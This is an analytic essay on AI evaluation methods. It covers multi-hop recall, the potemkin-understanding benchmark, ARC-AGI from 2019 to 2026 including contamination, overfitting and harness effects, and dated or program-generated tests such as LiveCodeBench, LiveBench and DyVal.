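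In October 2026, it was evidently still much harder for open models with thinking off to recall facts and combine them than to combine facts given in the prompt. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested such models using only facts that each model could recall individually. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models combined two facts from memory 37 to 64% of the time, and four or more at most 12% of the time. When the prompt supplied the facts under invented names, all three models combined two facts every time and three at least 94% of the time.

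Two-hop practice may not fix this. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. The models recalled about 97% of single facts but answered only about 1% of two-hop questions. When the researchers added two-hop statements about some of the people to the pretraining data, accuracy on new questions about those people rose as high as 76%, but it stayed at 1 to 2% for everyone else. A fresh twin with questions only about the practised people would make the weakness look fixed. The models had at most 774 million parameters, and larger ones might generalize better. However, *Physics of Language Models* (2026) found that the ability was only beginning to appear in models with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens.

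The design of the models may be part of the problem. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, built a model that processes its input twice and feeds the middle item, such as the spouse in Russ's case, into the second pass as an ordinary input token. When they trained it to predict only the answers, two of its three versions were almost perfect even on questions whose middle item had never appeared in two-hop practice. A standard model got almost none of these right. But when they trained the new design to predict every token, as developers do with language models, its accuracy on these questions rose and then fell.

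## Defining a concept and then using it: the potemkin test

Many web pages explain what a haiku is, so nearly any language model can reproduce the definition. Writing a new haiku, or noticing that a poem has one syllable too many, takes more than reciting the definition. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues tested whether models that define a concept correctly can also use it in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). They named the failure to do so after Potemkin villages, which are façades with nothing behind them.

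### Why exams work for people

An exam covers a tiny part of its subject, yet we usually trust the result. Mancoridis and colleagues explain that we do so because people misunderstand things in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get both the definition and every haiku wrong, so one question about the definition is enough to expose the mistake.

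They call a set of questions with this property a keystone. Let an interpretation f of a concept label every possible definition or example x as valid (1) or invalid (0), and let f* be the correct interpretation. A set of questions S is a keystone if, for every interpretation f that a person might hold,

if f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

and no smaller part of S would do. This rule covers only the interpretations that people hold. A model might have one that no person would, which matches f* on the whole keystone and departs from it elsewhere. Each case where it departs is a potemkin. If models have potemkins, passing an exam designed for people does not show that they understand the subject.

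In the paper's main example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then had to supply the last word of the third line in a poem whose other lines end in "out", "frost" and "lost", and it chose "soft". When the researchers asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it answered no. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that no person would give this combination of answers. The combination is odd, but "soft" sounds much like "frost" and "lost", so GPT-4o may have matched the wrong lines, a mistake a careless person could also make.

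*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) makes a similar claim about arithmetic, where models correctly explained how to compare decimals but could not reliably do it. It proposes that models learn to explain a procedure and to carry it out along separate pathways, much as small models seemed to store a fact and its reverse separately.

### Thirty-two concepts

The first procedure in the potemkin study uses 12 literary techniques, 9 concepts from game theory and 11 psychological biases. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to use each concept in three ways:

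- **Classify:** decide whether a given example is a real instance of the concept.
- **Generate:** write a new example that meets extra conditions, such as a paradox about friendship that uses dialogue and the word "gravity".
- **Edit:** change an example so that it becomes an instance of the concept, or stops being one.

The researchers counted mistakes only on concepts that the model had defined correctly. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers in each domain, averaged over the seven models.

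| Domain | Classify | Generate | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27 | 40 | 34 |
| Game theory | 21 | 71 | 42 |
| Psychological biases | 35 | 16 | 29 |
| Overall | 28 | 40 | 40 |

Guessing would give 50% wrong answers on the classification task, so the paper doubles the models' error rate on that task and reports 0.55, on a scale where 1 means no better than chance. (The conference version prints 0.44, but the seven models' rates in the same table average 0.55.) A critical post on LessWrong, *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, objects that doubling inflates the numbers, and halves the rates for all three tasks. But the paper doubled only the classification rate. GPT-4o's rate of 0.78 for generating game theory examples means seven wrong out of nine, and halving it would give three and a half. The 40% error rates for generating and editing are therefore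 the actual percentages of wrong answers.

Those errors are harder to interpret. The worst result, 71%, comes from tasks such as building a 3 × 3 table of payoffs with a specified number of Pareto optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where no player can gain without another losing. Often the table also could not repeat any number. A student who understands Pareto optimality might need several attempts, and a model could have the concept right but fail on the extra conditions.

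Classification was worst for psychological biases, where the correct answer is often a matter of opinion. The examples came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists voted on each bias, and the researchers kept the majority label. In one post, a 19-year-old worries about a girlfriend who guards her phone and avoids talking about herself. Reasonable readers could disagree about whether the writer shows naive cynicism, the habit of assuming that other people have selfish motives. The models did much better when they wrote their own examples of biases, and the experts judged only 16% of these wrong. Some of the classification errors were therefore probably disagreements about unclear posts.

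Faulty marking can change conclusions about a model. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* describes a benchmark that marked "5 dollars" wrong because its answer key listed "$5". In another case, DeepSeek-R1 rose sharply from third-to-last place after researchers revised the faulty questions. Nobody has published a similar audit of the potemkin questions.

### Would people do better?

The study has no human scores. Mancoridis and colleagues relied on their own judgement that people who understood the concepts would not make these mistakes, and chose examples to illustrate this. The LessWrong post's author replies that students often memorise definitions and pass exams without being able to apply them, but doubts that people would do as badly as the models.

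An extra analysis in the paper partly addresses this objection. To pass the keystone in that analysis, a model had to define a concept and also classify several examples correctly. The added requirement improved results on further questions only modestly. But the standard for understanding a concept was strict. A model had to get ten further questions right, which a model that is right 90% of the time would do in only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of cases.

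There is also good evidence that people can have one ability without a related one. Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, cite a study of more than 100,000 children, who generally understood language before they could produce it. Defining a concept and using it make different demands, so even a person who has the concept may score differently on the two. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test of reasoning about other people's beliefs because she misunderstands the wording. Without human scores for comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the difference between a model's scores on defining and using comes from a gap in its understanding.

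West, Lu and colleagues (2023) did test people in an earlier study, *The Generative AI Paradox*. They proposed that models can produce expert-looking work without understanding it, whereas people usually need to understand something before they can produce it. They gave 13 sets of language tasks to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and human workers. On 10 of the sets, at least one model beat people at producing answers but did worse than them at choosing the right answer from a list. GPT-4 picked the right summary of an article every time when the wrong options were off topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong.

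West and colleagues also questioned models about the models' own writing. GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who spent years sketching designs for a house, then answered that the friends had sketched only one. The researchers assumed that people would answer such questions about their own stories almost perfectly, but did not test this.

Later work often finds the opposite imbalance. Sieker and Zarrieß tested 14 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on choosing the word that suits a context, such as "the" or "a", and on completing a conclusion so that it follows from a set of statements. They also tested GPT-4o and two small open models on questions with a false premise, like one about the age of the current king of France. Many of the models were better at judging whether a response was appropriate than at producing an appropriate one. Most of the tasks required very short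 answers, so longer reasoning might have changed the result. Whether models are better at producing or judging evidently depends on the task.

### A model judges its own examples

The second procedure in the potemkin study needs no answer key. The researchers ask a model for an example of a concept, such as a slant rhyme (a pair of words that nearly rhyme), or for something that is not an example. In a separate query, they show the model its own text and ask whether it is a slant rhyme. They did this for five examples and five non-examples of each of the 32 concepts, or 320 texts per model, and calculated

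incoherence = 2 × share of texts on which the model's two answers conflict

so that 0 means perfect agreement and 1 means no better than chance. Scores for nine models ranged from 0.03 for o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o, although the paper's text gives the lowest as 0.02. GPT-4o therefore contradicted itself on about a third of its own texts. Reasoning models did well, with 0.04 for DeepSeek-R1 compared with 0.13 for DeepSeek-V3, which does not write out long reasoning. But so did Gemini 2.0 Flash, which scored 0.09 without it.

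Mancoridis and colleagues extended the idea to questions from MMLU. When a model answered a question correctly, they had it write five more on the same concept, answer them, and produce a version of each answer with a subtle error. The same model then marked all the answers. In one case, Claude wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers and correctly answered that they were third cousins, but later marked that answer wrong.

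In 31% of cases on average, the marking conflicted with what the model had set out to write. Some of these conflicts might come from a model that understands the concept but is bad at planting subtle errors, so the rate is not strictly a lower bound on misunderstanding. The paper treats it as one because either the answer or the marking must be wrong in each conflict, and some mistakes shared by both go unnoticed.

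The LessWrong post points out that reasoning models did no better here, and that DeepSeek-R1 did worse than DeepSeek-V3. One possible reason is that each model writes its own test. A stronger model may write harder questions and better-hidden errors, and score lower as a result. Unlike a fresh twin, which has to match the original in difficulty, a test that the model writes for itself has no fixed difficulty.

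### Leaked answers and trained agreement

Each procedure can make a failure look fixed when it isn't, but in different ways. The first uses fixed questions, which the researchers published with their labels. Only 290 are classification questions, so a later model could easily memorise the answers. These are also the cheapest to rerun, because much of the generated and edited work needs human markers. A developer could also produce thousands of practice examples for the 32 concepts. Testing the model on new concepts would help to reveal this, as would comparing its results on the old ones.

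The second procedure produces new texts every time, so there are no answers to leak. West and colleagues made the same point about their questions on stories that GPT-4 had just written. But developers can train a model to agree with itself, and some researchers are working on this because people increasingly have models check their own output.

Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, train a model to favour answers that it would approve when asked to judge them. They can't simply match the two probabilities. Helium and oganesson are both noble gases, so a model should approve either, but it will name helium far more often. They therefore compare how likely an answer is when the prompt asks for a right answer and when it asks for a wrong one:

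adjusted score = log p(answer, asked for a right one) − log p(answer, asked for a wrong one)

Training takes pairs of answers and raises the adjusted score of the one that the model, acting as a judge, rates higher. If the judgement is wrong, the model learns to produce the mistake it rated higher. To limit this, Rodriguez and colleagues also train on answers already labelled right or wrong, and drop pairs in which the model's judgement contradicts the labels. The correlation between the model's two roles, producing answers and judging them, was up to 27 percentage points higher than with the best earlier method. A developer who cared only about the consistency score could leave out the labels.

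Training could make a model more consistent without making it more accurate. Suppose a model writes what the prompt asked for 90% of the time and also judges texts correctly 90% of the time. If its two kinds of mistake never fall on the same text, its answers conflict on 20% of texts and its incoherence is 0.40. If they always fall on the same texts, its incoherence is 0. A model that writes every haiku with lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables and approves them all is perfectly consistent and always wrong. A consistency score therefore needs to be reported with two accuracy scores, one for the texts and one for the judgements, and someone other than the model has to mark both.

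Even in the 2025 results, the more consistent model was not always the more accurate one. Qwen2-VL failed every game theory generation task but contradicted itself on only 3% of the game theory texts in the incoherence test. Claude 3.5 had the lowest failure rate on those tasks, 22%, but contradicted itself on 52% of the texts. The incoherence test set no extra conditions, so Qwen2-VL may have written simpler examples that were correct, but we can't tell from its consistency score whether it did.

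### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published a re-run of the 32-concept benchmark on later models, so nobody has measured whether the gap between defining a concept and using it has closed. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) comes closest, with new self-consistency tests of ten models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 491 concepts that the models themselves identified in benchmark questions.

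The models were self-consistent on 94% of their examples and 83% of their non-examples. On the 2025 scale, these are about 0.11 and 0.33, which average 0.22. That equals the overall score of the nine earlier models, but the match means little because the concepts and prompts are different. Both studies tested GPT-4o, which was the least consistent model in 2025 but had nearly perfect scores on several tests about examples and attributes in 2026. The change must come from the tests, unless OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o explain it. Newer models show no clear trend either. GPT-5 was self-consistent on 96% of its non-examples, GPT-5.1 on 85% and GPT-5.2 on 84%, with fairly wide margins of error.

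The new tests also have a weakness the original did not. In ten of the twelve, the consistent answer is always "yes", because even when the text is a non-example, the model is asked whether it is an invalid example. A model that always said "yes" would get full marks on all ten. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated consistency from a tendency to say yes.

They also compared consistency with accuracy in medicine, using 215 AI mistakes that clinicians had confirmed. The more self-consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after the analysis allowed for their scores on medical exam questions. But within a single model, greater consistency on a concept did not predict more mistakes about it. The link between models also became much weaker without one of the twelve tests, in which a model gives a right answer with incomplete reasoning and then has to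 recognise that the reasoning is incomplete. With so few models, this is not good evidence that consistency causes mistakes, but it does show that developers still need to check the answers of a model with a high consistency score.

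## Hidden puzzles: ARC-AGI from 2019 to 2026

Anyone can download the questions for most of the tests described so far, or the program that makes them. The AI researcher François Chollet designed ARC-AGI, which was meant to be a test nobody could prepare for, partly by keeping some questions secret. He published the first version in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, now maintains the tests and runs yearly contests.

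### The puzzles and who gets to see them

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns each input grid into its output grid, then apply it to a new input in two attempts or fewer. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and language models receive the ten colours as digits. In this invented example, 3 means green, 6 means magenta, 0 means an empty cell, and slashes separate the rows.

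| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First example | 0 3 0 / 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 | 0 3 0 / 0 3 0 / 0 3 0 |
| Second example | 0 0 0 / 0 0 6 / 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 / 0 0 6 / 0 0 6 |
| Test | 6 0 0 / 0 0 3 / 0 0 0 | ? |

The first example fits a rule that fills the whole column. The second example excludes that rule because the cell above the 6 stays empty, so the colour must run down to the bottom edge. The answer is 6 0 0 / 6 0 3 / 6 0 3. Real puzzles are harder, but they require only concepts that small children have, such as objects, simple shapes and counting. People wrote all of the puzzles, and each has its own rule.

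ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format and more complicated rules. An average puzzle took people about 300 seconds, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) explains that anyone may train on the public puzzles, which show the format. The Foundation uses 120 semi-private puzzles to test commercial models and to rank entries during a contest. It keeps 120 private puzzles for the final scores, and runs the entries offline.

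The semi-private set exists because the Foundation cannot test a company's model without sending the questions to the company's servers. The company doesn't receive the answers, but a developer who kept the questions could solve them and train on the solutions, because a proposed rule that reproduces all the example outputs in a puzzle is probably right. Nobody has shown that any developer did this.

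In June 2026 the Foundation refused to run its hidden tasks on Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5, because of the company's terms for retaining customers' data. But by November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed Fable 5 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2. Either the terms had changed or the Foundation now thought the risk acceptable for these older tests. The list has no ARC-AGI-3 score for Fable 5, but several other models lack one too.

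### The o3 result

Ordinary language models did badly on ARC-AGI-1 for years. The best contest entry of 2024 reached 53.5% on the private set using test-time training, in which the program trains further on each puzzle's examples before answering it. In December 2024 the Foundation announced that o3, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, had scored 75.7% on the semi-private set, and 87.5% with far more computing power.

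The announcement also disclosed that OpenAI had trained the tested version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles. The Foundation had not tested a version without that training, so nobody could say how much it had helped. Critics thought the training made comparisons with earlier models unfair. OpenAI employees denied that they had fine-tuned a special version for the test, but their denial did not settle whether the puzzles had been part of o3's ordinary reinforcement learning.

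Developers are allowed to train on the public puzzles. Contest teams had worked with those puzzles since 2020 without getting near 75%, so access to them can't explain o3's whole score. But the result doesn't show how o3 would have done on its first encounter with this kind of puzzle, which is what Chollet wanted to measure.

### Overfitting puzzles that nobody has seen

A model overfits when it learns its training examples too closely and does badly on new ones. A hidden test is supposed to reveal this. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how a developer can defeat a hidden test without seeing any of its questions.

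The developer asks a model to invent more puzzles of the same type and solve them, keeps the solutions that a program can confirm, and trains the model on the reasoning that led to them. The improved model then repeats the process. After millions of puzzles, nearly any hidden puzzle will resemble one the model has practised on, so the model has much less to work out during the test. Training on puzzle generators creates the same problem, except that here a language model generates the puzzles.

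This works only if the hidden puzzles resemble the public ones, as they did in ARC-AGI-1 and 2. The hidden set was therefore in effect a fresh twin of the public set and, like other fresh twins, could not be used to tell whether a model had practiced on the same kind of puzzle.

The Foundation believes that something like this has happened, and its published evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. While solving a puzzle, the model wrote "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid". ARC-AGI assigns these colours to 3 and 6, but the prompt contained only digits and mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours. If the model had picked two different colours at random from the ten, it would have matched both digits about once in 90 tries.

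Gemini had therefore almost certainly learned from ARC material. It could have picked up the colour code, which has been public since 2019, from contest code and discussions, so Google need not have trained it on generated puzzles. Knowing that 6 is magenta is also not enough to solve a puzzle. ARC Prize (2025) says the overfitting is happening "either incidentally or intentionally, we cannot tell", and that the Foundation does not know how much it raises scores.

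A tester could change the colour code from puzzle to puzzle, as with the sums in shuffled digits. A drop in the score would show that the model depends on the usual code, but developers can also shuffle the colours in their practice puzzles.

The Foundation's own contests allow training on generated puzzles. NVARC, a team from the chip company NVIDIA, won in 2025 with a small model of 4 billion parameters, many synthetic puzzles and test-time training, scoring 24.03% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Training on many puzzles evidently didn't solve the test for a model that small with a contest's limited computing power, but a large developer can use a much larger model and much more computing power.

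### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in 16 colours and can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The game changes only when the player acts. The instructions in the standard test amount to "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", so the player has to work out what the keys do and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

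The Foundation hired developers to design the games and required each game to differ from existing video games and from the others in the collection. It tested the second requirement with program length. Two games were probably too similar if a single program could solve both and

length of the joint program ≤ ½ × (length of a program for game A + length of a program for game B)

Taken literally, this standard is lenient. Suppose the shortest program for each of two games has 400 lines, 300 of which are common to both. A joint program needs the 300 shared lines and 100 more for each game, or 500 in total. That is 37.5% shorter than the 800 lines of the separate programs, so the games count as different even though three quarters of each solution is the same. No joint program can be shorter than the shortest program for either game alone, so two such games would fail the check only if practically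 the same program solved both. The developers' own review of each design probably did more than this check to keep the games varied.

The more important change was to make the hidden games unlike the public ones. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private and 55 fully private. The public games are easier and share few mechanics with the hidden ones, so practising on close imitations of the public games should help less. However, the difference in difficulty also makes memorisation harder to detect. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones in July 2026, but the gap could be entirely due to the public games being easier.

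Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means only that every game met this threshold. OpenAI estimates from the Foundation's records that the average tester would score 48%.

The score depends on efficiency as well as success. For each level that a model finishes,

level score = (actions in the human baseline ÷ actions the model took)²

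with a cap slightly above 100%. An unfinished level scores zero, and later levels count for more. The baseline is roughly the median among the people who finished the level. A model that takes twice as many actions gets 25%, so if a model already finishes every level, halving its actions can quadruple its score. The Foundation stops a model at about five times the human number of actions, where a finished level would still earn about 4%.

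At launch the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on the semi-private games, and three competitors scored between 0.10% and 0.40%. Given the 4% floor, these scores mean the models finished little beyond the easy first levels.

Later that spring the Foundation read through 160 attempts by two newer models on the public games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the models repeatedly mistook the games for familiar ones, such as Tetris, Frogger or Pong. GPT-5.5 played one game as if it were Breakout, when the goal was to match combinations of keys. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of another game in 37 actions despite misunderstanding what a click did, then failed the second level because of the same misunderstanding. Models with extensive practice on games like these would be unlikely to make such mistakes. If such practice produced the later high scores,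 most of it probably came after the spring.

### What the harness remembered

At launch the Foundation decided to report official scores only with a plain harness that gave models no tools and no game-specific help. It had already hired researchers to build specialized harnesses around three public games, then tested these harnesses on the other public games, which the researchers had not seen. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

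The Foundation takes this as clear evidence that gains from such harnesses don't carry over to unseen games. But the game on which Opus improved wasn't one of the original three either, so the gain carried over to one new game but not to another.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed in July that the plain harness also affected scores. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and conclusions behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the history once it exceeded 175,000 characters.

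OpenAI changed two settings, both of which it already used in its own products. One kept the model's reasoning from turn to turn. The other, called compaction, summarised a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. On the public games, the same model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

Chollet accepted the main point. The Decoder quotes him as saying that a company may use its general settings if it did not develop them for ARC-AGI-3 and offers them to all its customers. He acknowledged that comparisons are less equal when companies use different settings, but thought this acceptable if the Foundation reports the settings and the cost. The same article presents OpenAI's score of 38.3% as beating the 30.2% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. This is probably unfair to Opus 5, because OpenAI's score comes from the easier public games and the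 Foundation normally scores models on the semi-private ones.

More specialised software raised public scores much further. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95.35% this way with no change to the model. When a game scored below 80, they reran it at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result, which raises the total somewhat. They could also study the public games while building the harness. To show how little a public score proves, the Foundation released its own harness, which scores 100% on these games by replaying human moves.

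Contest entrants had the same difficulty. When ARC Prize awarded a prize halfway through the 2026 contest, one winner said that results on the public games were a poor guide to the hidden leaderboard. The first-place team, Tufa Labs, found that hand-made tools hurt its model's performance, and that the model did better when it could write its own code as it went.

### From under 1% to 100%

In September the Foundation published two sets of results for OpenAI's next model. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness let the model carry forward notes it selected. A second harness, the provider adapter, also preserved the model's reasoning between turns and used compaction. The table shows several models' scores on the semi-private set. The autumn scores on the standard harness come from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*.

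| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | not reported |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.4% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The two figures for GPT-6 Astra are its best on each harness, at different levels of reasoning effort. At the same high level, switching from the standard harness to the adapter raised its score from 54.8% to 99.9%. The harness also changes which company leads in November, with Fable 5.2 ahead on the standard harness and GPT-6.2 Astra ahead with the adapter.

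But harness changes cannot explain the rise since July. On the standard harness, OpenAI's score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months. With reasoning retained, it rose from 38.3% on the easier public games to 99.9% on the semi-private ones. The squared formula makes the improvement in actions look larger than it is, but GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

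### The 2026 contest

Every score in that table required the Foundation to send its semi-private games to a company. The yearly contest avoids this, because entries run without internet access and the final ranking uses the private tasks.

The Foundation announced the 2026 results on 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25% on the private puzzles, as Faisal reports, compared with the previous year's winning score of 24.03%. With 120 puzzles, the margin of error is about 5 points either way, far smaller than the 67-point rise. Four teams passed the Foundation's 85% target for its grand prize, which it awarded for the first time, according to EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026). Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, but the grand prize for that test remains unclaimed.

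Across the two contests, 8,466 teams made 98,208 submissions. With so many attempts, some entries will score well on the running leaderboard by luck, and a team that keeps adjusting its program based on its leaderboard scores can overfit to the puzzles without seeing them. Using a separate private set of puzzles for the final ranking guards against this.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the leading entries. The entry scored 87.22 on the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3's, using an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which Frieder compressed to fit the contest's hardware. For the grid puzzles, several agents independently wrote and tested programs, and another component revised their answers. For the games, each agent tried short series of actions and kept files of the rules it had confirmed and ruled out. Frieder did not train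 any weights on the test games and credits the result to many small choices rather than one decisive method.

Systems that a team can run on a few graphics cards now do well on tasks that the Foundation has never sent to a commercial model, so leakage through company servers is unlikely to explain the general rise in scores. These results do not rule out mass practice, or leakage for any particular commercial score.

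### Adaptation or practice

The ARC-AGI-3 results could mean that models learned to adapt to unfamiliar situations, or that developers trained them on so many similar games that the hidden ones were no longer unfamiliar. The Foundation tries to keep specially prepared systems, including those trained on lookalike games, off its official leaderboard. But it cannot inspect the training data of the commercial models it tests.

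The harness effect is some of the best evidence that models learn during play. If GPT-6 Astra had already known the rules of each game, forgetting its earlier reasoning should have lowered its score only slightly, but the score fell from 99.9% to 54.8%. More reasoning also raised Astra's score on the standard harness, from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. The Foundation also observed it turning each game into a set of logical rules and inventing a shorthand to track the state, as one would hope to see from a player working out a new game.

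All of this is evidence that the model had not memorised the games, but a model with a lot of practice might behave the same way. It could have learned that one key often rotates an object, that a shape in the corner is often the target, and that it helps to test each key once first. It would still have to find out which of these applied to the new game and remember what it had found. Someone who has played hundreds of puzzle games learns a new one quickly for the same reason.

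A high score on the static grids of ARC-AGI-2 doesn't guarantee a high score on the newer ARC-AGI-3. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 83.9% on ARC-AGI-2, and Inkling 2 Small, a model from the company Thinking Machines, scores 81.7%. On ARC-AGI-3 they score 72.44% and 2.55%. The difference would probably be smaller if ARC-AGI-2 measured a general ability to handle new rules. The models may have had different harnesses, and Anthropic may have trained Sonnet on games like those in ARC-AGI-3. It may also have trained Sonnet more thoroughly to work as an agent on long tasks in general, which would count as a real improvement. The scores alone don't distinguish between these explanations.

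Other games offer a rough control. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ends. The model did this in July, when its official ARC-AGI-3 score was still 7.8%. It could therefore already play some games that nobody had designed as a test for AI. However, Slay the Spire 2 is the sequel to a well-documented game, and the model played it with different software.

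The Foundation connects the year's results to AI proofs in mathematics, including those for the forced Navier–Stokes equations and the Riemann hypothesis, and says both draw on the same skills of setting goals, planning, remembering and exploring. Practice on coloured grids would not produce such proofs, so models clearly improved at far more than this test. But developers also train models intensively on mathematics, so success there doesn't show how well a model handles a kind of task it hasn't been trained on.

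A more direct test would give the July and November models a new set of games with a different interface, perhaps in text or on a network of connected points. Both would use the same harness, and the designers would reveal nothing beforehand. If practice on ARC-like games explains most of the gain, the November models should lose much of their lead. The test would work only once, because developers could train on the new format after its first release. The Foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. Scores from its first days will be more informative about adaptation than later ones, provided that the first harness lets the models retain what they have worked out.

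## Secret, dated and generated tests: what each rules out

The ARC Prize Foundation commissioned 135 original video games, which few groups could do. Cheaper ways to get unfamiliar questions are to collect newly published ones, generate them with a program, or write one set and keep it secret.

### Questions newer than the model

Programming websites hold regular contests with new problems. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collects 511 of these problems, published between May 2023 and May 2024, and records the date of each. A tester can then give a model only the problems published after its training data ends.

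The dates also allow a before-and-after comparison. On problems from LeetCode, one of the websites, GPT-4o did considerably worse from November 2023 on, when its training data ends. A DeepSeek model did much worse on problems published after August 2023, just before its release. Jain and colleagues conclude that both models had probably trained on the older problems. The different timing of the drops supports this, because a run of hard contests would have lowered both scores at once. But LeetCode supplied only 235 problems over 13 months, or about 18 a month. If a model solves half of them, the standard error of its monthly score is about 12 points, so a drop has to last several months to be good evidence.

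Later problems may also be harder. LiveCodeBench sorts its problems by the websites' own difficulty ratings, which helps. A tester can also run an older model that finished training before either period:

excess drop = (before − after, tested model) − (before − after, older model)

Suppose the tested model scores 70% on problems from the six months before its cutoff and 50% on those from the six months after. The older model scores 45% and 35% on the same two sets. Since the older model's score also drops by 10 points, contamination could explain about 10 points of the tested model's 20-point drop.

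The cutoff date may be uncertain. If a company does not publish one, Jain and colleagues use the model's release date, which is safer but excludes months of usable problems. A published date may also apply only to pretraining, and later training stages may use newer material.

A bigger difficulty is that a new problem can reuse the solution to an old one. Most of the near-copies of CodeForces problems in Olmo 3's training data, for example, looked different from the originals but shared an algorithm with them. A dated test is therefore much better at ruling out recall of the exact problem than at ruling out practice on a similar one.

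New mathematics contests have the same strengths and weaknesses. The MathArena project tests models on them soon after the problems appear, but the supply is small. The AIME, for example, provides 30 problems a year. If a model's true accuracy on such problems is 80%, its score on one year's contest has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

In *LiveBench*, White, Dooley and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to 1,000 questions in 18 tasks. In one task, the model corrects spelling mistakes that a program has inserted into recent research abstracts. In another, it puts the shuffled sentences of a new film's plot summary back in order. The team replaces about a sixth of the questions each month and holds back the new ones for a month, so part of the test is always secret. *Position* (2026), which uses LiveBench scores for 58 models, describes the same schedule.

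White and colleagues acknowledge that some of their questions are probably contaminated, including contest problems from November 2023 that they changed only slightly. To discourage training on the tasks themselves, they also keep the programs that generate the questions private and make the questions harder at each update. But a developer can see from the published questions what a plot-summary task looks like and produce thousands more.

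The updates make scores harder to compare over time, because White and colleagues replace the oldest and easiest tasks first, so an unchanged model's score will tend to fall. They re-run the models after each update, but keep only 40 to 50 on the leaderboard, with about two versions from each family. To check whether a gap has closed since 2024, a reader may therefore have to run the older model themselves, on questions newer than both models.

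### Questions written by a program

A program can write new questions whenever a tester needs them. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DyVal*, build each question from its solution. For an arithmetic question, their program draws a tree, puts random numbers from 1 to 10 at the bottom, and gives each higher point an operation to perform on the points below it. A small tree might look like this:

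A = 5, B = 3, C = 4, D = 2

E = A × B = 15

F = C + D = 6

G = E − F = 9

The program then turns each point into a sentence. The model reads that the value of A is 5, that E is the product of A and B, and so on, then has to work out G. The program calculates the answer as it builds the tree, so nobody has to write an answer key.

A deeper tree makes the chain of steps longer, and a wider one gives each operation more numbers. The four standard levels range from one operation to seven. The program can also add irrelevant sentences or shuffle the order so that the model has to find where to start.

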